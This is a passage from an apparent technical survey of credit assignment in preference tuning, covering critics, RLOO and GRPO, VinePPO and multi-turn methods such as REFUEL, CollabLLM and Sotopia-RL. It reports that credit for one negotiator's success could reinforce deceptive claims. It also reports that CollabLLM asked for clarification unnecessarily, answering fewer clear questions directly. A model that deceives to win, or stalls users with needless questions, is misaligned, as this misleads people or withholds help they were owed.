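The result depends heavily on how PPO rescales the rewards. Yin and colleagues found that the typical reward for a segment varies with the segment's position in the response, so they subtracted a mean and divided by a standard deviation fitted to each position. With a single mean and standard deviation for all segments, the Phi3-mini score fell from 31.05 to 17.34, and with no rescaling it was 19.64. Both scores are far below the 27.05 for whole-response rewards.

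One possible reason is that the reward model learns from the average of the segment rewards, while PPO maximises their sum. If three segments score 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, a fourth that scores 0.3 lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.45 but raises the sum from 1.5 to 1.8. Maximising the sum therefore favours adding mediocre text. Subtracting the usual reward for each position removes much of this effect, and the versions with cruder rescaling did produce longer responses.

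Yin and colleagues also used an ordinary whole-response reward model to reward segments. The score dropped to 14.39, below the untuned model's, and responses were about a third as long as under whole-response rewards. This supports the objection that ordinary reward models cannot reliably score parts of a response, although it doesn't test RED's exact formula.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, avoid scoring unfinished text. They argue that people judge claims, refusals and tone, which take whole sentences to express, and that dividing a noisy judgement too finely can amplify the noise. Their method replaces one sentence at a time with several variants and records how the score of the complete response changes. From these changes it fits an influence vector for each sentence. A bargaining formula then turns the vectors into positive numbers u_s, and a small network divides each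 sentence's share among its tokens:

$$r_{s,t}=\frac{u_s}{\sum_j u_j}\;c_{s,t}\;r(x,y)$$

The token weights c_{s,t} add up to 1 within each sentence. If a response scores 0.8, a sentence with a 75% share gets 0.6, and a token with a weight of 0.5 in that sentence gets 0.3.

Like attention credit, this formula gives every part of a response credit of the same sign, and it can reward a harmful sentence. If the influence vectors are all at right angles to one another, the bargaining formula makes u_s equal to the length of the sentence's vector. That length measures how strongly the score depends on the sentence, and it is the same whether the sentence raises or lowers the score by a given amount.

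Chen and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, their method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%. It also moved the policy further from the reference model, so the advantage could come from better credit assignment, the larger change to the policy, or both.

The experiments only partly support the argument for sentences. At high learning rates, a version that divided rewards only among tokens was more prone to early instability. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by only about 7. With a reward model judging the same responses, the margins were 5 and about 9 points, so which level contributed more depends on the judge.

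### Token signals under low-rank adapters

Many teams tune a model with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train small added matrices. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that using LoRA can make token credit unreliable when it is computed from the policy's own output probabilities. Because the adapter changes those probabilities only slightly, a token's *surprisal*, −log π, mostly reflects how unlikely the token already was under the frozen model. The size of its log-ratio, |log(π/π_ref)|, is close to zero for nearly all tokens. Dividing such small numbers by their sum can either make all the weights almost equal or put nearly all the credit on a few arbitrary tokens.

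To detect this, Lafuente-Mercado measures the effective share of tokens that receive credit:

$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

where the weights w_t add up to 1. Equal weights give a share of 1. If 5 tokens out of 100 split the credit equally, the share is 0.05.

The proposed alternative, adapter-residual credit assignment (ARCA), runs the model with the adapter on and off. It gives each token credit in proportion to how far the adapter moves the last internal vector at that position. The experiment used math problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so it tests the credit signals without a learned reward model. All the runs in the table trained adapters of the same size on Qwen3-1.7B.

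| Token credit | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy, one answer | At least one of four answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.052 | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy after the token | 0.073 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Size of log-ratio | 0.055 | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The three signals based on output probabilities concentrated credit on a few tokens, while ARCA spread it more widely. But giving every token equal credit produced the best accuracy on single answers. Each configuration ran once and answered 200 test problems, so differences of about 3 points could easily be chance. No run trained all the weights, so it is unclear whether adapters caused the concentration or these signals are always this uneven.

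The argument applies to signals from the policy's own outputs. A separate reward model can still supply useful token credit when the policy has an adapter. Hu and colleagues trained their policies with LoRA, and DATC still outperformed equal credit. A team that wants token credit from the policy's log-ratios should first check the effective share on a few hundred responses and compare the results with equal credit and with shuffled weights.

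## Treating the response as one action, or learning a value function

Training can also compare a response's whole reward with the reward the policy was expected to earn. PPO uses a critic to make this comparison at every token. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and GRPO make it once per response and give every token the same credit. A critic takes memory and computing time, so its per-token credit has to improve training enough to justify using one.

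### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic reads the prompt and the text so far, s_t, and predicts the average reward that the policy will earn from there, V(s_t). It usually starts as a copy of the reference model or the reward model, with an output layer that gives a single number. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that responses actually earn. The change in prediction caused by one token is the *temporal-difference error*:

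$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward at token t, and γ is a discount factor, normally 1 for language models. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds up these errors from the current token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 0.8. The critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 after the first three tokens. With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, the advantages are:

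| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 (the reward) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training discourages the second token at λ = 0, because the prediction fell after it, but encourages it at λ = 1, because the response ended above the 0.6 predicted before it. At λ = 1, the errors add up to the final reward minus V(s_t), so the critic provides only a baseline, and its mistakes add only noise. At lower values of λ, the critic's mistakes can also bias the credit. If the true value after the second token were 0.6, that token would deserve no blame, but training with λ = 0 would still discourage it.

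*Back to Basics* tested four values of λ while tuning Llama-7B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward rose steadily with λ and was highest at λ = 1. The paper explains that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so updates are not very noisy, and reducing the noise further is not worth the bias that lowering λ would add. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) also found λ = 1 best for mathematics, after searching between 0.95 and 1. When λ = 1 and the reward includes no KL penalty, two tokens in the same response receive different advantages only because the critic assigns them different baselines.

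### One baseline for each response

The simplest alternative to a critic is to subtract the average of all rewards seen so far in training. This ignores differences between prompts, so every response to an easy prompt can look good. A leave-one-out baseline corrects for this by sampling k responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

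This method is called RLOO. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, μ, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

For four responses scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, μ is 3 and s is 1.87:

| Score | Leave-one-out baseline | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO baseline | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | 3 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | 3 | −0.53 |
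| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

(This standard deviation divides by 4. Dividing by 3 would make the GRPO advantages 13% smaller.)

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that GRPO's estimate is biased because each response's own reward is part of its baseline. But with four responses, subtracting the group average gives exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage, so this step only rescales the update. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the scores were 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03, the leave-one-out advantages would be a hundred times smaller, but GRPO's would stay the same. In preference tuning, a gap of a few hundredths may be only reward model noise, and GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a real difference.

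### The case for simple methods in preference tuning

*Back to Basics* made the first strong case that preference tuning does not need a critic. It compared several methods on Reddit summaries and conversations. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those in the datasets. In the table, "token-level policy gradient" is close to PPO with λ = 1 and no limit on the size of updates. It credits each token with the rewards from that token onward, minus a learned baseline.

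| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The largest gap is probably due more to a problem with that PPO run than to a weakness of critics in general. On conversations with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO, so the run may have gone wrong. Using several responses per prompt may also explain part of RLOO's advantage.

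The fairest test of token-level credit compares REINFORCE with the token-level policy gradient. Without a learned baseline, REINFORCE was ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Token-level credit therefore had no visible benefit, although small differences could be due to chance and no people judged the responses. REINFORCE and RLOO also have no critic, so they keep three models in memory instead of PPO's four. Kazemnejad and colleagues say the critic and its optimiser take up 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

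Results from 2025 and 2026 on preference tasks are mixed. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm and Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs did well with equal credit for every token, while Hu and colleagues' DATC beat GRPO by reweighting tokens. None of these results isolates the effect of a critic.

Much of the recent work on credit assignment addresses longer tasks. Zhang reviews 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026: 21 for reasoning, 31 for agents or mixed uses, and 4 for groups of agents. A typical response in RLHF is about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on hard competition problems. Zhang calls equal credit crude but says it works for shorter responses.

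### How accurate critics are

A critic can improve credit assignment only if its predictions are accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers. They took partial solutions from training, had the policy finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of that value at first, and the proportion rose to at most 65% during training.

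The critic was even worse at choosing between next steps. Given five continuations of the same text, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Its errors also grew as the solution went on. The researchers suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps, which resemble the training data, while later steps vary more.

A standard check had not revealed the problem. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, which would normally indicate that it was well trained. But it may have done this mostly by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it tell a good step from a bad one within the same solution.

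VinePPO estimates values by sampling continuations instead of using a critic. At each step of a response, it has the current policy finish the text nine times and averages the rewards. If three of the nine continuations started before a step succeed, and eight of the nine started after it succeed, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or 0.56, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The policy is not trained directly on these extra continuations.

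These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. The task made this easier, because most partial solutions must have been nearly certain to succeed or fail. If a partial solution has a 50% chance of success, nine continuations can never give an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both sets of problems. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in less time than PPO took, about two thirds as long with the larger model and a third as long with the smaller. At the same accuracy on training problems, it also had higher test accuracy than the other methods.

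A method that needs less computation estimates values from responses the policy has already sampled. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) introduces TEMPO, which arranges the responses to a prompt in a tree and values each shared opening by the average reward of the responses that begin with it. Suppose the responses scored 1 and 2 share one opening, and those scored 3 and 6 share another. The openings have values of 1.5 and 4.5, and the prompt has a value of 3. In the response scored 3, TEMPO gives the opening a credit of 1.5 and the rest a credit of −1.5, whereas RLOO and GRPO would give the whole response zero because its score equals the average. TEMPO beat PPO and GRPO on mathematics and medical questions in similar training time. It has fewer shared openings to value when responses diverge after a few words, as open-ended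 answers often do.

The VinePPO procedure could also be used in preference tuning, because a policy can continue any partial response and a reward model can score the result. Given the critic results, teams that use PPO on preferences have reason to run the same test on their own critics, checking whether they can pick the best of several next sentences. But the experiments do not show that more accurate values would produce responses that people prefer. Unlike a mathematics checker judging a final answer, a reward model can be wrong. If it is, fresh continuations would accurately estimate the wrong reward, and more efficient training might lead to over-optimisation sooner.

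### Groups of tokens as actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a response into short groups of tokens, called *macro actions*, and PPO gives each group one advantage. A group length of one token gives ordinary token-level PPO, and a group as long as the response gives a method close to RLOO or GRPO. The researchers tried groups based on grammar and on how predictable the next token was, but fixed-length groups worked best.

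Suppose we divide the four-token example into two pairs. The critic's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over the first pair, and the response then receives a reward of 0.8. At λ = 0, the advantages are −0.2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The first token now also gets the negative advantage caused by the second token, but the critic's predictions need to be accurate at fewer points.

Grouping also brings early tokens closer to the reward. At λ = 0.95, the last temporal-difference error in a 200-token response has a weight of about 1/27,000 in the first token's advantage. With groups of five tokens, the last error's weight in the first group's advantage is about 1/7. At λ = 1 the weight is always 1, so a team may get part of this benefit by raising λ instead.

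Chai and colleagues report gains over token-level PPO of up to 30% on summaries and programming, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering, using Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their method reached the same reward as PPO 1.7 to 2 times faster, with no extra computation per step. GPT-4 and human judges compared responses on only 50 examples per task, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Because these gains are relative to PPO, they do not show whether grouping beats RLOO.

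### Judging outcomes or judging steps

A team can ask people to judge each step instead of estimating its value. This is called *process supervision*, whereas *outcome supervision* judges only the finished response. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that step-by-step human checking improved results by about 8% when they trained a model to select correct mathematics solutions. Judging every step also takes people much longer than judging only the finished response.

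Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcomes need not contain much less information. Their method fits a model of step rewards so that the rewards in each recorded attempt add up to its total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any offline method that needs them. For tasks with H steps and n recorded attempts, the filled-in rewards add an error of at most order

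$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C measures how well the data cover individual steps, N is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed chance of failure. A similar result holds for preferences, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

A model can rank the options at each step correctly even if its errors on individual steps cancel out in the total. Suppose two openings lead to the same situation, from which there are two possible endings, and the data include all four combinations. If the model gets all four totals right, any error must be the same for both openings, and the opposite for both endings. Such an error shifts reward between the opening and the ending but doesn't change the ranking of the options within each part.

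This argument requires different openings to lead to the same situation. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the options in the recorded attempts were chosen at random, and the situation depends only on the step number. A policy that always makes the right choice has a step coverage coefficient of 2 but a whole-attempt coefficient of 1,024. In ordinary text generation, the situation includes all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues note that step coverage then amounts to whole-response coverage. The theorem still applies but no longer gives an exponential saving.

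They also examine step rewards estimated from continuations. Suppose a cautious opening always leads to a reward of 0.6, while an ambitious one leads to 1 if continued well and 0 otherwise. The current policy chooses the cautious opening and would continue the ambitious one badly. If each step's reward is its expected final reward under this policy, the cautious path totals 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the best path totals 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the cautious path. If each step's reward is its advantage instead, the cautious path totals 0 and the best path totals −0.6 + 1 = 0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy. VinePPO estimates advantages of this kind.

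In the online setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a single dataset could cover all the candidate policies well, learning from outcomes needs only about H times as many attempts as learning from steps. Learning from preferences needs the same number as learning from outcomes, up to constant factors. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem with d features in which a number of attempts proportional to d² is enough to learn from step rewards, while learning from outcomes requires a number exponential in d. Almost every attempt in that kind of problem earns the same total reward, so the learner has little to guide its search.

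Ren and Xie identify a simpler way that learning from offline data can fail. Their method, OPAC, can learn efficiently from one score per attempt when the goal is the sum of the step rewards. But if an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, any offline method may need on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps, even when the data cover each step well. With 20 steps and 100,000 recorded attempts, their bound still allows an expected loss of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

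Preference judgements are usually not all-or-nothing, because people can prefer the better of two flawed answers. A judge who rejects every answer with any factual error comes closer to that extreme. For long factual answers, it would make sense to ask that judge to mark the errors or to prefer answers with fewer of them.

### When finer credit speeds up training

These theorems show how many judged attempts are enough to find a good policy, but they usually assume that the learner can solve its optimisation problem exactly. In practice, gradient training on outcomes can be slow or unstable even when the outcomes contain enough information.

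Suppose every response to a prompt contains the same 20 independent choices, and each choice adds or subtracts 0.1 from the reward with equal probability. For any one choice, the average reward is 0.2 higher with the good option than with the bad one, but the other 19 choices add noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. If every choice is credited with the response's full reward, it takes about 76 responses for the effect of one choice to reach two standard errors. The same responses also provide information about the other 19 choices. A perfect critic would reveal the effect of every choice from a single response.

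Fresh continuations would be a poor substitute in this case. Nine continuations from each of 20 points require about as much text as 95 full responses, and the resulting estimates would still be noisy. Sampling 76 ordinary responses would be better. Continuations become more useful when responses differ so much that the same choice seldom recurs, when a few steps determine the result, or when generating text takes much less compute than training on it.

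RLOO is therefore a sensible first choice for most preference tuning on responses of a few hundred tokens. If training is slow or unstable, a team can try more responses per prompt before adding a critic or macro actions, and compare the methods at equal computing time.

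## Assigning credit across the turns of a conversation

Preference tuning usually treats a conversation as one long prompt followed by a single response to judge. This leaves out the response's effect on later turns, including the user's next message, which the model doesn't control. A question the model asks early may also earn no reward until several turns later.

Raters who judge single turns tend to favour answering at once. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a chatbot should usually answer directly but should ask for details when it lacks the information to answer well. A rater who can't see the user's reply can hardly tell whether answering or asking is better.

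### A question that pays off later

Suppose a user asks for a farewell speech for a colleague without saying whether it should be funny or serious, and users are equally likely to want either. The model can write a funny speech at once or ask which kind the user wants. If it writes a funny speech and the user wanted a serious one, the user corrects it and gets a second speech, but is less satisfied. Asking takes a little of the user's time.

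| First response | Score for that turn alone | Conversation score, user wants funny | Conversation score, user wants serious | Average conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny speech | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The question scores lower on its own turn but leads to better conversations on average. Suppose the question makes up 5% of the reference model's first responses, β is 0.1, and the KL penalty applies only to the first response. The question then makes up 0.3% of first responses under the optimal policy for the turn scores and 19% under the optimal policy for the conversation scores.

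The question's value also depends on what the model does next. If it ignored the user's reply and guessed anyway, asking would only add a delay.

### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues have a judge compare two finished conversations that started from the same prompt. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent, π′, on

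$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where P is the chance that the judge prefers π's conversation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy holds two conversations from the same prompt with a simulated user.
2. A preference model reads both and estimates the chance that the first is better.
3. A critic and generalised advantage estimation assign credit to whole turns instead of tokens.
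4. A policy-gradient update with a KL penalty then changes the policy.

The critic compares the current conversation with another that starts from the first turn. If the model has already offended the user by turn 5, every possible response may lose to a conversation that avoided the offence. For problems small enough that every situation can be listed, Lang and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

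MTPO was tested on conversations between a teacher, which was trained, and a simulated student with a preferred way of learning. The language model Gemini Ultra supplied the original preferences and judged 1,000 conversations per method. At 770 million parameters, MTPO-τ, a version that blends the current policy with the reference model, beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time and multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF only 55% of the time at that size, but 82% of the time at 3 billion parameters.

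A stronger single-turn baseline continued the conversation after each of two responses and compared the endings. When a smaller model judged the results, MTPO-τ still won 63% of comparisons against the RLHF version of this baseline. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a response's future value become biased as the policy changes. No people judged the conversations, so the results show better alignment with Gemini's preferences, which was the stated aim.

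In a second test, the policy played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. Training on preference comparisons, which give no numerical reward, did almost as well as training on the price itself, with scores of 57.1 and 58.4.

### Luck in the user's replies

The derivation of DPO assumes that the next state is known once the model acts, which is true when the model appends a token but not when a user replies. The derivation therefore does not directly apply to training on pairs of whole conversations by adding up the log-ratios of the model's responses. Leaving the user's messages out of that sum is still correct, because the same user model replies to both policies and its probabilities cancel.

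Let R be the conversation's final reward, V\* the best value the policy can expect from a given point, and Q\* the best it can expect after a given response, before the user replies. For a conversation of H turns, the best policy satisfies

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}=R-V^*(s_1)-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})-Q^*(s_h,y_h)\big]$$

The term V\*(s₁) cancels between two conversations with the same prompt, but the terms in square brackets, which measure luck in the user's replies, do not.

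Suppose two conversations both open with the funny speech. One scores 1.0 because the user is pleased, and the other scores 0.5 because the user wanted a serious speech. Ignoring the KL penalty, the opening was worth 0.75 in both, so the whole difference in score is luck. DPO would still favour the model's later responses in the first conversation over those in the second, even if rewriting the speech was the best thing to do there.

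Recording only the winner causes another problem when outcomes are random. Suppose 70% of users want the funny speech, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards ten times the scores in the table. The question still has the higher average score, 0.90 against 0.85, but it wins only 48% of comparisons. DPO on the two opening responses would therefore favour the speech. That is a mistake if the goal is the highest average reward, but not if the goal is to win as often as possible, as in MTPO.

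### Regressing on differences in future reward

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid both problems by comparing two responses at the same turn and fitting the average difference in later reward. Their method, REFUEL, collects each training example as follows:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two responses, y and y′, to the same conversation so far, s.
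3. It continues the conversation separately after each response.
4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, giving R and R′.

The next policy minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}-(R-R')\right)^2$$

where π_t is the current policy, which also serves as the reference for that round. In the original speech example, R − R′ for the question against the speech is −0.1 if both users want a funny speech and 0.4 if both want a serious one. A squared error is lowest at the average, 0.15, which is the true difference in value. The value of the shared conversation cancels, so REFUEL needs no critic.

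REFUEL also trains the policy on conversations like those it will have in use. Single-turn methods often take the earlier turns from a dataset in which another model wrote the responses. In use, the tuned policy has to continue from its own earlier responses, which lead to different conversations from those in the dataset.

Gao and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to simulate the user. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 on 500 conversations. REBEL uses the same loss as REFUEL, so the first four rows show the effect of where the earlier turns came from and which turns the method trained on.

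| Method | Source of earlier turns | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | Current policy | Any | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | – | – | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

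Both changes helped on average, and REFUEL's advantage came in later turns. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5 but not on average. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the pattern across turns is more convincing than any single gap.

REFUEL also did best on fixed lists of questions from existing conversations. On one dataset, it won 79.6% of comparisons, compared with 73.4% for REBEL trained on the last turn of its own conversations. But the questions stay the same however the model responds, so this test can't show whether asking for clarification helps.

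Like other methods that rely on the current policy's continuations, REFUEL is unlikely to teach a model to ask questions if the model never asks them or doesn't yet use the replies. Gao and colleagues guarantee performance only relative to policies that the training conversations cover.

### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also score a response by what follows it, but usually look only a few turns ahead. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article the user wants to write. For each candidate response, the method simulates several continuations and averages

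$$\text{task score}-\min(\lambda\times\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{engagement}$$

The task score measures how well the result matches the hidden goal, λ sets the penalty for a long conversation, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. CollabLLM then ranks the responses by their average scores and trains on them with DPO, or uses the averages as rewards in PPO. Averaging several continuations reduces the effect of luck in a single simulated reply.

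In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. The starting model made several unrequested choices, such as removing common words, and its final program was wrong. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences, and its program passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the starting model's direct answer. The simulated reward was much higher for CollabLLM's questions, especially when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead.

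The table compares the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same model prompted to ask questions and with CollabLLM trained by online DPO. BLEU measures overlap with the wording of the hidden article.

| Task | Measure | Starting model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | Pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

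CollabLLM also generated fewer tokens per conversation on all three tasks. Its gains in rated engagement were much larger, but training had rewarded engagement directly.

The trained model sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the starting model, but it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

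### Labelling utterances in hindsight

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, avoid simulating several futures for each response by labelling finished conversations. They use Sotopia, an environment in which two models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates each utterance's contribution, A, from 0 to 1. The label is

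$$r_t=G\times A(a_t,\text{conversation})$$

where G is the score for achieving the character's goal. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 gets 4.5 in a conversation that scores 9 and 1.5 in one that scores 3.

A reward model learns to predict these labels from the conversation up to each utterance, because the later turns won't be available when it scores new responses. GRPO then trains the policy one utterance at a time. The final version averages labels for the goal, for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge.

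Yu and colleagues compared ways of assigning credit, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harder Sotopia scenarios. The first row is for a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

| Credit for the goal | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Full score to every utterance | 5.61 |
| Full score to one utterance | 6.64 |
| Score divided into shares | 6.74 |
| Score times a separate rating for each utterance | 7.21 |

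Equal credit often works well within a single response, but it was harmful here. Adding the relationship and knowledge labels raised the goal score to 7.81. The score was only 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled utterances without seeing what came next, so hindsight accounted for much of the benefit.

Human ratings support only part of this gain. Moving from Sotopia-π, an earlier training method, to the goal-only reward raised the score by 0.37 in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.39 in human ratings. Adding the other two labels raised it by another 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 in human ratings.

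Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better result. A method that credits utterances for one character's success could therefore reinforce deception unless the reward also penalises it.

### Comparing unfinished conversations

Finished conversations take a long time to read, so a team may want people to compare unfinished ones. But people then judge partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this by giving each unfinished sequence the score

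$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here r is the reward for what has already happened, and V is the rater's estimate of what will follow. The difference between two scores goes into the Bradley-Terry model, and training fits r and V together. The policy then maximises only r.

Suppose one conversation stops after a speech worth 0.6, and the other stops after a question that the rater expects to lead to a speech worth 0.9. A reward model without V would give the question a reward of 0.9, and a policy trained on that reward might keep asking questions without ever writing the speech. With V, the question can have a reward of zero, and V can assign 0.9 to the speech expected to follow. If the rater is wrong about what the policy will do next, the error can affect V and leave the reward unchanged.

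Another approach scores each action by its advantage, or how it compares with the best available action. This also accounts for the future, but Marklund and Van Roy show that it can recover the wrong goal when the rater misunderstands how the environment works. They prove that if r and V together explain all the rater's choices between partial sequences, r alone gives the rater's preferences over complete futures. They assume that rewards can represent those preferences and that the rater judges unfinished sequences consistently with some belief about the future.

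Conversations make r and V harder to separate. When all comparisons start from the same prompt and every history is unique, assigning a question r = 0.9 and V = 0 explains the choices as well as assigning it r = 0 and V = 0.9. Including some finished conversations, with V fixed at zero, would help because it ties the sum of the rewards to the final result.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea only on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. Training recovered nearly the same reward from both people's choices, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 15,000 comparisons. Learning was faster when both sequences ended in the same place, because V then cancelled out. Two different conversations never end with the same history, so this shortcut is hard to apply to language models.

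### Turn-level credit for agents

Zhang's survey covers many turn-level methods for agents that search, use tools or run code. From its descriptions, most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable outcomes:

- Turn-PPO treats each response and the feedback to it as one step. Its tests used a simulated shop and a box-pushing puzzle.
- GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. Its tests used household tasks in text and the simulated shop.
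- AgentPRM trains a critic to value each turn, and its tests covered tool use, programming and web navigation.
- CriticSearch has a language model assess each search after seeing the whole attempt and the correct answer. Its tests used questions that require several searches.

Some methods use a preference loss without learning from people's preferences. SWEET-RL uses a DPO-style loss, but its critic is given the correct answer during training. iStar pairs successful attempts with failed ones.

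Other methods use a language model's judgements. TARL has a model score each turn, but its reported gain is in the share of tasks completed. ITPO is closer to preference tuning because its tests involve tutoring and recommendations. It starts with sparse rewards for outcomes and derives credit for each turn from changes in the policy's probabilities. Zhang does not describe a test on human comparisons for any of these methods.

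GiGPO needs states that recur, and CriticSearch needs a known answer, so their gains may not carry over to open-ended conversation. Zhang regards credit assignment with uncertain or subjective rewards as largely unsolved and suggests giving less weight to credit when the reward model is less confident.

### How much to trust simulated users

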